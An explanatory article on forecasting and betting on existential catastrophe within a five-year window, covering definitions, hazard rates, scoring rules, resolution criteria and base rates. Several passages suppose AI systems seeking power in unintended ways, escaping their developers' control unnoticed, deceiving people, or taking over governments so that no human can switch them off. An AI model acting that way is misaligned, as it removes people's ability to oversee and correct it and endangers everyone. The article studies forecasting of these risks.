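# Forecasting and betting on existential catastrophe within five years

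## What a five-year forecast of existential catastrophe says

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), bet money on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky feared it would, and Caplan called the worry fanciful in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity or permanently removes most of its potential. A forecast of one names the event and gives the probability that it will happen within a set period, called the window. Near-term forecasts often use a window of about five years. A bet on existential catastrophe is a forecast with money attached. People use forecasts to decide how much to spend on prevention, what to work on, or which side of a bet to take, and for each of these they need to know exactly which event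 the probability refers to.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Most writers on the subject define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares their definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), starting with Nick Bostrom's from 2013, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Toby Ord's definition is shorter: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two as essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for "Earth-originating intelligent life".

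Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists two others: a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that keeps civilisation running but locks it into a form with little or no value. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a takeover might kill very few people.

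A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a disaster that humanity survives. The usual threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were specialists in the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the XPT, a catastrophe was any event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction was any fall of the population below 5,000. Four invented cases show how the categories differ.

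| Event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | More than 10% dead in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of humanity, and the rest recover | No | No | Yes |
| A worldwide regime takes permanent control and kills few | No | Yes | No |
| A nuclear war kills 60%, and civilisation never returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2030 at 0.85% and the probability of extinction at 0.01%. Mistaking the first figure for the second would overstate the extinction forecast by a factor of 85. The same medians for 2100 were 9.05% and 1%, so the ratio between them is not fixed. Neither figure is a forecast of existential catastrophe, because neither includes a permanent dictatorship with a low death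 toll. The 2017 bet also excludes this case, because it counts the world as not ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface, however badly.

Counting deaths does have the advantage of not depending on what happens later. Permanence is a claim about the whole future, and Greaves points out that an observer just after a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. She argues that a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown should still count as an existential catastrophe, so she defines the term by lost expected value. The event must remove a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of the future's average value across its possible courses. This definition seems philosophically right, but it means that two honest people could look at the same world at the end of a five-year window and disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened.

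### A probability for something that happens once

People often use probabilities for single events, and a 10% forecast of existential catastrophe for 1 January 2030 is one of these. Some people conclude that the number means nothing, because the date will come only once and 10% therefore can't be a frequency. Such a number can still guide decisions. Greaves recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Nobody could rerun the crisis to check his estimate, but anyone who believed it could use it to decide how much to give up for a settlement.

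On an evidential reading, which Greaves uses for much of her paper, such a number measures how strongly a person's evidence at a given time supports the claim. Two forecasters with different evidence can then give different probabilities without either reasoning badly, and a forecaster should change her number when new evidence comes in.

A bettor can use a probability to set a price, and someone deciding whether to prevent a harm can use it to set a spending limit. Someone who gives an ordinary event a probability of 10% should pay up to $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if the event happens, and should be glad to sell the ticket for more than $10. An engineer who sees a 10% chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage can justify spending up to $5 million on a barrier that would certainly prevent the damage. Both sums assume stakes small enough that the person cares only about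 the average result. The betting rule doesn't work for the end of the world, because the ticket holder would have no use for the $100. The spending rule still applies, though it is hard to put a figure on the damage.

The probabilities given to single events must also be consistent with one another, and anyone can check this before the window closes. Extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, if every extinction within the window would count as one, and a catastrophe by 2030 cannot be more probable than the same catastrophe by 2050. People break such rules surprisingly easily. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn of forecasters who rate a war in the next three years as less likely than a war in one of those years. They consider such checks most valuable when outcomes take a long time to arrive.

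### From five years to one year

Forecasts come with different windows, and comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard is the same every year and call it *h*. The world gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through five with probability (1 − *h*)⁵. The five-year probability *p* is whatever remains:

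*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵, and so *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/5).

A five-year forecast of 10% implies a hazard of about 2.1% a year, because the fifth root of 0.9 is about 0.979. Dividing 10% by five gives 2%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut fails for large probabilities. A five-year forecast of 90% implies a hazard of 37% a year, but dividing by five gives 18%.

Converting forecasts to a five-year window shows how widely they differ. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later bet from the view of the sceptical bettor, who guessed an extinction risk of 10⁻⁷ a year over the next ten years, or one chance in two million over five years. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, within five years at most, and put the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%. If AGI were certain to arrive in that time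 and any doom also occurred within the five years, his five-year figure would be about 90%. If doom might take longer, the figure would be lower, but his two numbers aren't enough to calculate it.

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, about a century after the date of his book. Hadshar lists this estimate beside the tournament's figures. Spread evenly, the risk is roughly 0.18% a year, or 0.9% in five years. A forecast of 10% for the next five years is therefore about eleven times Ord's average risk. If risk continued at that higher rate, the chance of catastrophe within a century would be 88%. Most people who give high short-term numbers presumably think the risk is concentrated in a few particular years.

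Two forecasters who both start with a five-year probability of about 10% should give different forecasts after two safe years if one assumes a constant hazard and the other a rising one. With a constant hazard, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining three years is 6.1%. With yearly hazards of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, it is 8.7%, because more of the risk falls in the later years.

### Scoring an ordinary forecast

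Forecasts of existential catastrophe are unusually hard to judge, so it helps to start with an ordinary forecast. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and the candidate loses, the loss alone doesn't make her wrong, because she gave that result a 30% chance.

One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so one election cannot show it. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. If the incumbent party wins half of all elections, a forecaster who says 50% every time will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which elections the incumbent is more likely to win.

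A scoring rule grades each forecast and so rewards informative ones too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if she loses. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. It comes to 0.36 after a win and 1.20 after a loss. (Published versions differ: Karger and colleagues double the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 2, and leave the minus sign off the log score.)

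Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 70% but considers reporting a different number, perhaps to look bold or cautious. Her expected score is 0.7 times her score after a win plus 0.3 times her score after a loss.

| Report | Brier if win | Brier if loss | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
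| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under both the Brier score and the log score, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her true probability, and this holds for any event, not just the election. If she believes *p* and reports *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better. Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule that rewards true reporting in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

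Plausible scoring rules can fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose the organisers graded forecasts by their distance from the outcome, without squaring it, so that lower scores were better. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would have an expected score of 0.42 if she reported 70%, and 0.30 if she reported 100%. She would do best to claim certainty she does not have.

The two proper rules treat rare events differently. If one engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing this year, another gives it 0.01%, and the dam fails, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1, even though their forecasts differed by a factor of 100. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Karger and colleagues prefer the log score for existential risks because it separates such forecasts more clearly, and because a forecaster who calls something impossible can never recover if it happens.

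Karger and colleagues also report an objection to using proper scoring rules for existential risk. Some scholars argue that the score should penalize underestimating such a risk more than overestimating it, because underestimating is a far worse mistake. Karger and colleagues answer that the difference in stakes should be weighed in the decision, after the forecast is made. The flood example shows why they are right. The engineer's calculation already includes the $50 million in damage. If she also raised the probability of a flood from 10% to 20% because the damage would be so bad, she would count it twice and build a barrier that costs more than it is worth.

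### Why the end of the world is a harder case

The argument for honesty in the election assumes that the forecaster will receive her score whichever way the vote goes. She weighs a possible 0.09 against a possible 0.49 because someone will be there to give her either score. If humanity dies out, nobody will be, so a forecaster who cares only about her score loses nothing by reporting zero. The problem is less severe for events short of extinction. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave many people who could score the forecast. A permanent dystopia would also leave people, but they might not know enough to score it. Greaves imagines a regime whose subjects reasonably keep hoping for recovery because only its inner circle knows that none is possible.

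The other difficulty is the lack of similar past cases. Elections recur, so a forecaster can look up how often incumbents win, and her readers can look up how often she has been right. No existential catastrophe has happened, and even an event that meets the XPT's lower threshold may have no precedent, since Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* finds it unclear whether anything in recorded history killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

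Without such a record, disagreements can last. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at 0.01%, and its AI experts put it at 0.35%, according to Hadshar. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing the best arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. A few hundred election results would help considerably in showing whose probabilities to trust, but this question will have only one result. If no catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, which are too close for one result to show which group to trust.

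## Writing a question that can be resolved

The result of a forecast is useful only if people agree on what it was. A forecast question's resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. An election question needs only a line of criteria, since an official body will publish the winner. The writer of a catastrophe question has to specify how much harm counts, what must have caused it and by what date, which evidence to accept, who will judge, and what to do if the judge no longer exists.

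### How much harm counts

The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so resolving the question doesn't require proof that everyone has died. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked only about "human extinction", with no further details. A forecaster who expected a few thousand survivors could therefore fairly have given the two questions different probabilities.

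The 2017 bet is stricter. On a literal reading of its clause about "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins if a single village survives. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reused the clause for a bet with Greg Colbourn that has the same deadline.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, uses a much looser threshold in its Ragnarök series. Metaculus user Tamay (2018) wrote the lead question, on whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100. Further questions cover particular causes and the size of the loss. In this series, a catastrophe is a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Near-extinction also requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million of today's 8 billion people, which is 80,000 times the XPT's threshold for extinction.

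| Wording | Harm that counts | 4,000 people survive | 300 million survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 bet | No biological humans on the Earth's surface | No | No |
| XPT extinction | Fewer than 5,000 humans | Yes | No |
| Ragnarök near-extinction | Population down 95% within 25 years | Yes | Yes |
| XPT catastrophe | More than 10% of humans dead within five years | Yes | Yes |

The XPT's 10% threshold is based on deaths, while the one in Metaculus's Ragnarök series is based on the fall in population, which births partly offset. Suppose a disaster killed 850 million of 8 billion people, spread evenly over five years, while the population otherwise kept growing by about 70 million a year. More than 10% of humanity would have died, so the disaster would count as a catastrophe in the XPT, but it wouldn't on Metaculus because the population would have fallen by only 500 million, or about 6%.

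### What must have caused it

Someone deciding whether to pay for AI safety or for vaccine research needs a forecast for each cause, but when a question names a cause, people can also dispute what the cause was. The 2017 bet covers only AGI outside human control. Caplan would win if a person who controlled an AGI deliberately used it to end the world, but lose if someone had "just built an AGI and turned it loose". He would have accepted the same odds on an end from any cause, because he couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended. The distinction will therefore probably never affect that bet. It would matter a great deal after a disaster that killed 10% of humanity, because billions of survivors could argue about the cause.

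Questions about separate causes also overlap. A commenter on the forum page *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both count by 2100, so the forecasts for each cause may add up to more than the chance of at least one catastrophe. One disaster can also have two causes, as when a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen. The XPT's organisers avoided adding up separate forecasts by asking forecasters directly for the total risk.

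### When it must happen

A deadline can give a bet a clear result even when the outcome is close. Caplan won an earlier bet that no major member would officially leave the European Union by 1 January 2020, because Britain left 30 days after that date. The underlying disagreement was about whether the Union was close to collapse. The result was fair on that question, but if Britain had left slightly sooner, the wrong side would have won.

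A catastrophe may also start before the deadline and finish after it. Suppose a question about a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity has a deadline of 31 December 2031. A terrorist releases an engineered pathogen that November, and it has killed 1% of humanity by the deadline and 40% a year later. The answer is no if the harm must be complete by the deadline, as with the XPT's threshold of fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2030. If the catastrophe only has to begin by then, the answer is yes, though nobody will know for some months.

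Ragnarök's 25-year window allows for slow disasters, but Metaculus does not always wait that long to resolve its questions. The question on "other risks" (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2021) closes to forecasts at the end of 2099 and is due to resolve 25 years later. The AI question (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019) is due to resolve in June 2101, and the natural pandemics question (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2024) is due to resolve the day after forecasting closes. A pandemic that began in 2098 and took ten years to kill 95% of humanity would fit the definition, but nobody could know that on the scheduled day.

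Waiting 25 years to resolve a five-year question would defeat its purpose. A better compromise is probably to require that the disaster begin within the five years and to allow one more year for the deaths. This rule fails if nobody can tell when the disaster began. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control in the fourth year, go unnoticed, and kill people in the ninth.

### Losses that only the future can confirm

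An extra year doesn't help when the definition includes permanence. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify permanence. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million continuous years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million.

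This definition is clear, but a question using it could not resolve yes for collapse until about a million years had passed. It could resolve no much sooner if civilisation never collapsed or soon recovered. If civilisation had collapsed and not recovered by the end of the window, the question would stay open. The definition also leaves out lasting tyranny, because a worldwide dictatorship with a working economy and billions of subjects would meet neither condition.

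A writer who needs an answer by the deadline could keep the measure of collapse and drop the million-year requirement. She might ask whether world output will be below $1 trillion, about 1% of its 2022 level, in the last year of the window. A collapse that people reversed within fifty years would then count too. She could instead ask a panel at the deadline how likely recovery is, and count the event as a catastrophe if the median answer is below 10%. This comes closer to what Greaves means by lost expected value, but it makes the result depend on the panel's opinion, and panel members living under a worldwide tyranny might be afraid to answer honestly.

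Most writers count deaths instead. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* calls a threat to humanity's long-term course "much harder to adjudicate" than severe worldwide damage. It uses a death toll of 10%, the upper limit of disasters observed so far, as a rough threshold for such a threat. That figure is a guess about when civilisation would be in danger, so if a question using it resolved yes, that wouldn't show that the loss was permanent.

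### What evidence to accept: the Rees–Pinker bet

It is easier to count deaths than to establish what caused them, as two scientists found when they bet on a biological disaster. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020, so a disaster that began on that day could still have counted.

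The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), an article the two wrote together. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees thought that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would have the means to cause such a disaster. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also noted that past bioterror had killed very few people.

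The terms specified how to count casualties but not what evidence would be used to decide the cause. The casualty figure would be the highest reported by any of three health bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and would exclude indirect deaths.

The science writer Matt Ridley puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at half a million or more by the end of June 2020, with another 1.4 million by December, well past the bet's six-month threshold. Rees's prediction excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker wouldn't have taken the bet otherwise, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan.

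The two men discussed the bet by email when it came due in January 2021. Most experts then favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but neither man thought he could dismiss a laboratory leak, so they agreed to wait. By June they were writing that the bet might never be settled.

Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, calls his original bet with Rees "too-vague-to-settle" and says they adopted the criterion and deadline of a Metaculus question instead. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who favours the leak theory, went through the list in December 2024 and found that the CDC and its European, Canadian and Japanese counterparts had taken no position. He expected nothing from the Chinese agency or the WHO, and Public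 Health England no longer existed.

Tamay's question resolved as No in January 2025, so Pinker won the bet under the agreed rule. But shortly before the deadline he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so by his own estimate the facts probably favoured Rees. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin.

Scientists have not settled where COVID came from. Twenty-three of the 27 original members of a WHO advisory group on the origins of new pathogens write in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source. The group delivered its report in June 2025, when some of its requests were still outstanding.

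Under the replacement rule, Pinker won if the agencies gave no opinion, and they had no duty to give one and good political reasons not to. Rees and Pinker could have required two agencies to take a position either way and cancelled the bet otherwise. That would have been more even-handed, but the bet would probably have ended without a winner. If a question must be resolved, figures that an agency publishes anyway, such as death counts, are a safer basis than a verdict it might never give.

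### Who decides

*Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* is a market on Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers to questions. Its creator promises to resolve it only once he is more than 98% confident of the answer and expects no more relevant evidence soon, which he warns may take many years. This rule guards against a hasty mistake, but it's no use to someone who needs a result at the end of a five-year window.

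A question that relies on an official finding can also end without a clear answer. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) was about whether a federal body would conclude before June 2022 that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei. It resolved as Ambiguous in December 2021.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters to predict the crowd's opinion about the cause, rather than the cause itself. The question resolved to the crowd's consensus on a companion question on 1 October 2021. The organisers admitted that people could game the pair by entering dishonest forecasts on the companion question, and asked forecasters not to do so.

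Some larger bets have been resolved by polling opinion. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported that its writer had won $250,000 by betting that two years of new evidence would not move polls of superforecasters towards a laboratory origin for Covid. The polls hardly moved. He says he was betting partly on the merits of the case, but at least as much on the thesis that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after a controversial event. Such a bet is easy to resolve, but the result is better evidence of how often superforecasters change their minds than of where the virus came from.

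The 2017 bettors dealt with hidden facts differently, by relying on appearances. Under their terms, the world has not ended if everyone still seems to be alive on the Earth's surface and nobody definitely knows of an AGI disaster, even if an AGI might be deceiving people. A third party whom both men accept settles any remaining ambiguity. A concealed takeover would not count under this rule, but a judge can apply the rule on the day the bet resolves.

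### If the judge or the platform disappears

Five years is long enough for a website to close or for its owners to rewrite a question. Public Health England, one of the 11 agencies on the Rees–Pinker list, no longer existed by the bet's final deadline. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, two living bettors who agree on the winner settle the bet themselves. Otherwise the foundation decides, and it may choose a new charity if the original no longer exists and the winner has died. Bettors must still trust the foundation to last. If a bettor dies, the 2017 Rees–Pinker bet passes to his heirs.

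People who use a platform's question for a bet should keep their own copy of the criteria and name a second judge, preferably in another country. They could agree to cancel the bet if the platform changes the wording, unless both sides accept the change. Cancelling it whenever the platform disappears is riskier, because a war that killed 15% of humanity could easily destroy the platform too, and the person who predicted the war would get no credit.

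### Three questions from one claim

Take the claim "AI will probably finish us within five years". The word "probably" belongs in the forecast, as a number, and "finish us" could mean at least three things. With a window from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, the first question might be:

> Will fewer than 5,000 humans be alive at the end of 31 December 2031, with AI as the main cause?

If a question asks whether the number of human survivors will fall below a very low threshold by a deadline, almost anyone could easily verify a no. Judges would hardly ever need to rule on the cause, because a disaster that large would leave no one able to judge. But the question excludes catastrophes with more survivors, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and extinctions still in progress at the deadline.

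> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will AI be the main cause of the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start?

People would survive to confirm a yes to this question, but it covers far more disasters. Humanity would recover from some of them, so a yes would not prove the original claim. The question also brings back the difficulty over COVID-19. If soldiers launched nuclear missiles after an AI system gave them a false warning, honest judges could disagree about the main cause. The writer can reduce this problem by first asking whether 10% of people will die from any cause, and then separately asking whether AI will be the cause if they do.

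> On 31 December 2031, will most of the world's people live under governments controlled by AI systems that no human institution can overrule or switch off, with no more than 10% of humanity having died because of AI since 1 January 2027?

This question covers an AI takeover that a death count would miss, but someone would have to judge whether almost every term in it applies. A government may keep the legal right to overrule an AI system but be too afraid to use it. People might also have handed over power willingly and be content with the result. One wording that Jhrosenberg discusses deals with willing handovers by asking whether the group that appointed the AIs would later think it much better to have kept control. He calls its complexity unfortunate. The question also doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent, and people might regain control in 2032.

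Suppose a forecaster gives the original claim a probability of 60%, and gives these three questions 35%, 45% and 10%. Every extinction that counts in the first question also counts in the second, and the second and third cannot both come true, so the probability that at least one of the three comes true is 45% + 10% = 55%. This includes some disasters from which humanity would recover. At least five points of her 60% must therefore refer to something else, perhaps a disaster that begins before the deadline and becomes fatal after it. She can either say what that is or lower her estimate.

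## Estimating the probability for a short window

For most events, a forecaster can start with a base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. Human extinction has never happened, but a long enough period without it still limits how high the risk can be.

### Base rates when nothing has happened

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, so that a species survives *t* years with probability e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the species would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a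 year, it would have had one chance in ten, so that rate is unlikely but possible. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and counting from its origin gives a limit ten times lower.

| Yearly risk | Record of survival | Chance of surviving so long at that risk | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years | About 1 in a million | 1 in 2,800 (0.036%) |
| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 17,400 (0.006%) |
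| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 174,000 (0.0006%) |

These figures are upper limits, and the real risk could be far below them. Their great advantage is that they cover every natural cause at once. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors point out that a forecaster who instead listed the hazards and added up their probabilities could not be confident that the list was complete. They also checked whether the record is biased because only survivors can observe it, and judged the effect small.

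The method applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistory, so it does not cover nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, which our ancestors did not face. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within five years must attribute nearly all of that risk to human activity, because even the loosest upper limit on natural risk over the same period is about 280 times smaller.

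For human-made dangers the record is much shorter. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a record of 81 years. Laplace's rule of succession, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* years, the rule gives it a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in the next year. With *s* = 0 and *n* = 81, that is 1/83, or 1.2%. For five years, the forecaster multiplies the chances of getting through each one, lengthening the record by a year each time:

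82/83 × 83/84 × 84/85 × 85/86 × 86/87 = 82/87 = 94.3%.

The chance of nuclear war within five years is then 5.7%. This number depends on both the record and the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before looking at the record. Laplace's rule has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without. A forecaster who would have expected one nuclear war a century could instead add one year with a war and 99 without. The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the estimate. Its last column gives the same calculation for a catastrophe from modern AI, counting the roughly four years without one since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

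| Imaginary years added | Five-year risk after 81 quiet years | Five-year risk after 4 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with the event, 1 without | 5.7% | 50% |
| 1 with the event, 99 without | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 1 with the event, 999 without | 0.46% | 0.50% |

With an 81-year record, the highest estimate is 12 times the lowest. With a four-year record, it is 100 times the lowest. A record that short hardly affects the estimates, so any base rate for catastrophe from a new technology is essentially a prior.

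Laplace's rule also doesn't depend on what the event is. Humanity has gone 81 years since 1945 without becoming extinct, so the rule gives extinction within five years a probability of 5.7% too. If the count starts 200,000 years ago, the probability falls to 0.0025%, about 2,300 times lower. The rule seems reasonable for nuclear war, where there are decades of relevant experience, but it is close to useless for AI.

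### Multiplying along a chain of steps

A nuclear war would not necessarily kill more than 10% of humanity, so the base rate for nuclear war overstates the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. In 2022, after 77 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gave a 9.3% probability of one within eight years. Hadshar reports that the XPT's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.5% to a nuclear catastrophe by 2030. The two figures are consistent if about one nuclear war in 19 would kill more than 10% of humanity. Splitting a forecast into the probability of one event and the probability that another follows from it lets people argue about each part separately.

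Longer chains work in the same way. Hadshar gives the first four steps of an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation. He considered events up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to deploy: 40%.
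- Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

The product is 13.5%. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's figure for the final outcome as 5%, so the probability that the damage leads to that outcome must be about 37%.

Every date in such a chain has to match the window. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but gives the first step a probability of only 20% by 2031. Her answer falls from 5% to about 1.5%. If she also thinks half of the resulting disasters would still be unfolding at the deadline, it falls to about 0.8%. People often forget this last adjustment, which matters much more over five years than over fifty.

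The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Consider four invented failures that could all contribute to a disaster: a company skips its safety tests, a regulator fails to act, and so on. If there is an arms race between countries, each failure has a 90% chance. Without an arms race, each has a 10% chance. The chance of a race is 30%, so each failure taken alone has a probability of 34%. A forecaster who treats them as independent will multiply 34% by itself four times and get 1.3%. The correct probability that all four happen is

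0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.1⁴ = 19.7%,

which is 15 times higher. The first failure would be evidence of an arms race, and an arms race would make the other failures likely.

Splitting an event into many steps can lower the estimate even without this mistake. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and few people feel comfortable assigning 97% or 99% to a step they have just listed. One check is to estimate the same outcome using three steps and then using ten. If the estimates differ widely, at least one set of conditional probabilities is wrong.

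A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. If a forecaster correctly puts one route at 0.5% but has missed four others, each independent and equally likely, the total is about 2.5%. A correct figure for one route is therefore a lower limit on the probability of the outcome.

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), is about finding the missing routes. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A forecaster cannot consciously assign a probability to an event in the last group. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate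 their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta.

Scenario writing can introduce its own error, because a vivid story often seems more probable than a bare one even though every added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues think their process would also restrain pessimism, since underwriters would have to put limits on the probability of each implausible story. The process would probably help a forecaster notice a route to catastrophe she had missed, but she cannot use it to learn how many others remain.

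For extinction, the hardest step to estimate is usually the last one. *Extinction of the human species* points out that any such disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live. The XPT's forecasters disagreed about whether AI could or would do this. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others answered that an AI would have many possible means, including engineered pathogens and technologies that do not exist yet, and might need to succeed only once. Two people who agree on every earlier step could still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of 100 because they disagree about this one.

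### Scaling down a forecast for a century

Many published estimates run to 2070, 2100 or later, and the five-year risk they imply depends on how the hazard changes over time. Ord's estimate of one in six by 2120 comes to about 0.9% for five years if the hazard is constant, but his estimate does not require that. Other paths that also reach one in six by 2120 give very different results. If the hazard rises steadily from zero at the start of 2021, the risk for 2027 to 2031 is about 0.15%. If it starts high and halves every 20 years, the risk for the same window is about 2.4%.

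The calculation can also be reversed to test a high short-term forecast. On Ord's total, a 10% risk between 2027 and 2031 would account for 58% of the century's accumulated hazard. Someone who accepts Ord's total may have a good reason to forecast 10%, such as a belief that AI will pass human ability within the window and that the danger will soon be over, whatever the outcome. AI makes up 10 percentage points of Ord's total of almost 17, so a view about when advanced AI will arrive would change the timing of most of the risk he estimates.

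Scaling is more reliable for comparing two long-range estimates than for producing a short-range one. Hadshar lists two estimates of the risk from AI, Ord's 10% by 2120 and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. If each risk is spread evenly over its period, the two estimates agree at about 0.5% per five years, even though Ord's total is twice Carlsmith's.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The XPT gives some evidence on timing because its forecasters answered for several dates. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through a four-stage process, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning and rewards for accuracy. For dates after 2030, the organisers judged accuracy by how well forecasters predicted the forecasts of others, a method called reciprocal scoring. The medians for catastrophe and extinction were as follows.

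| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
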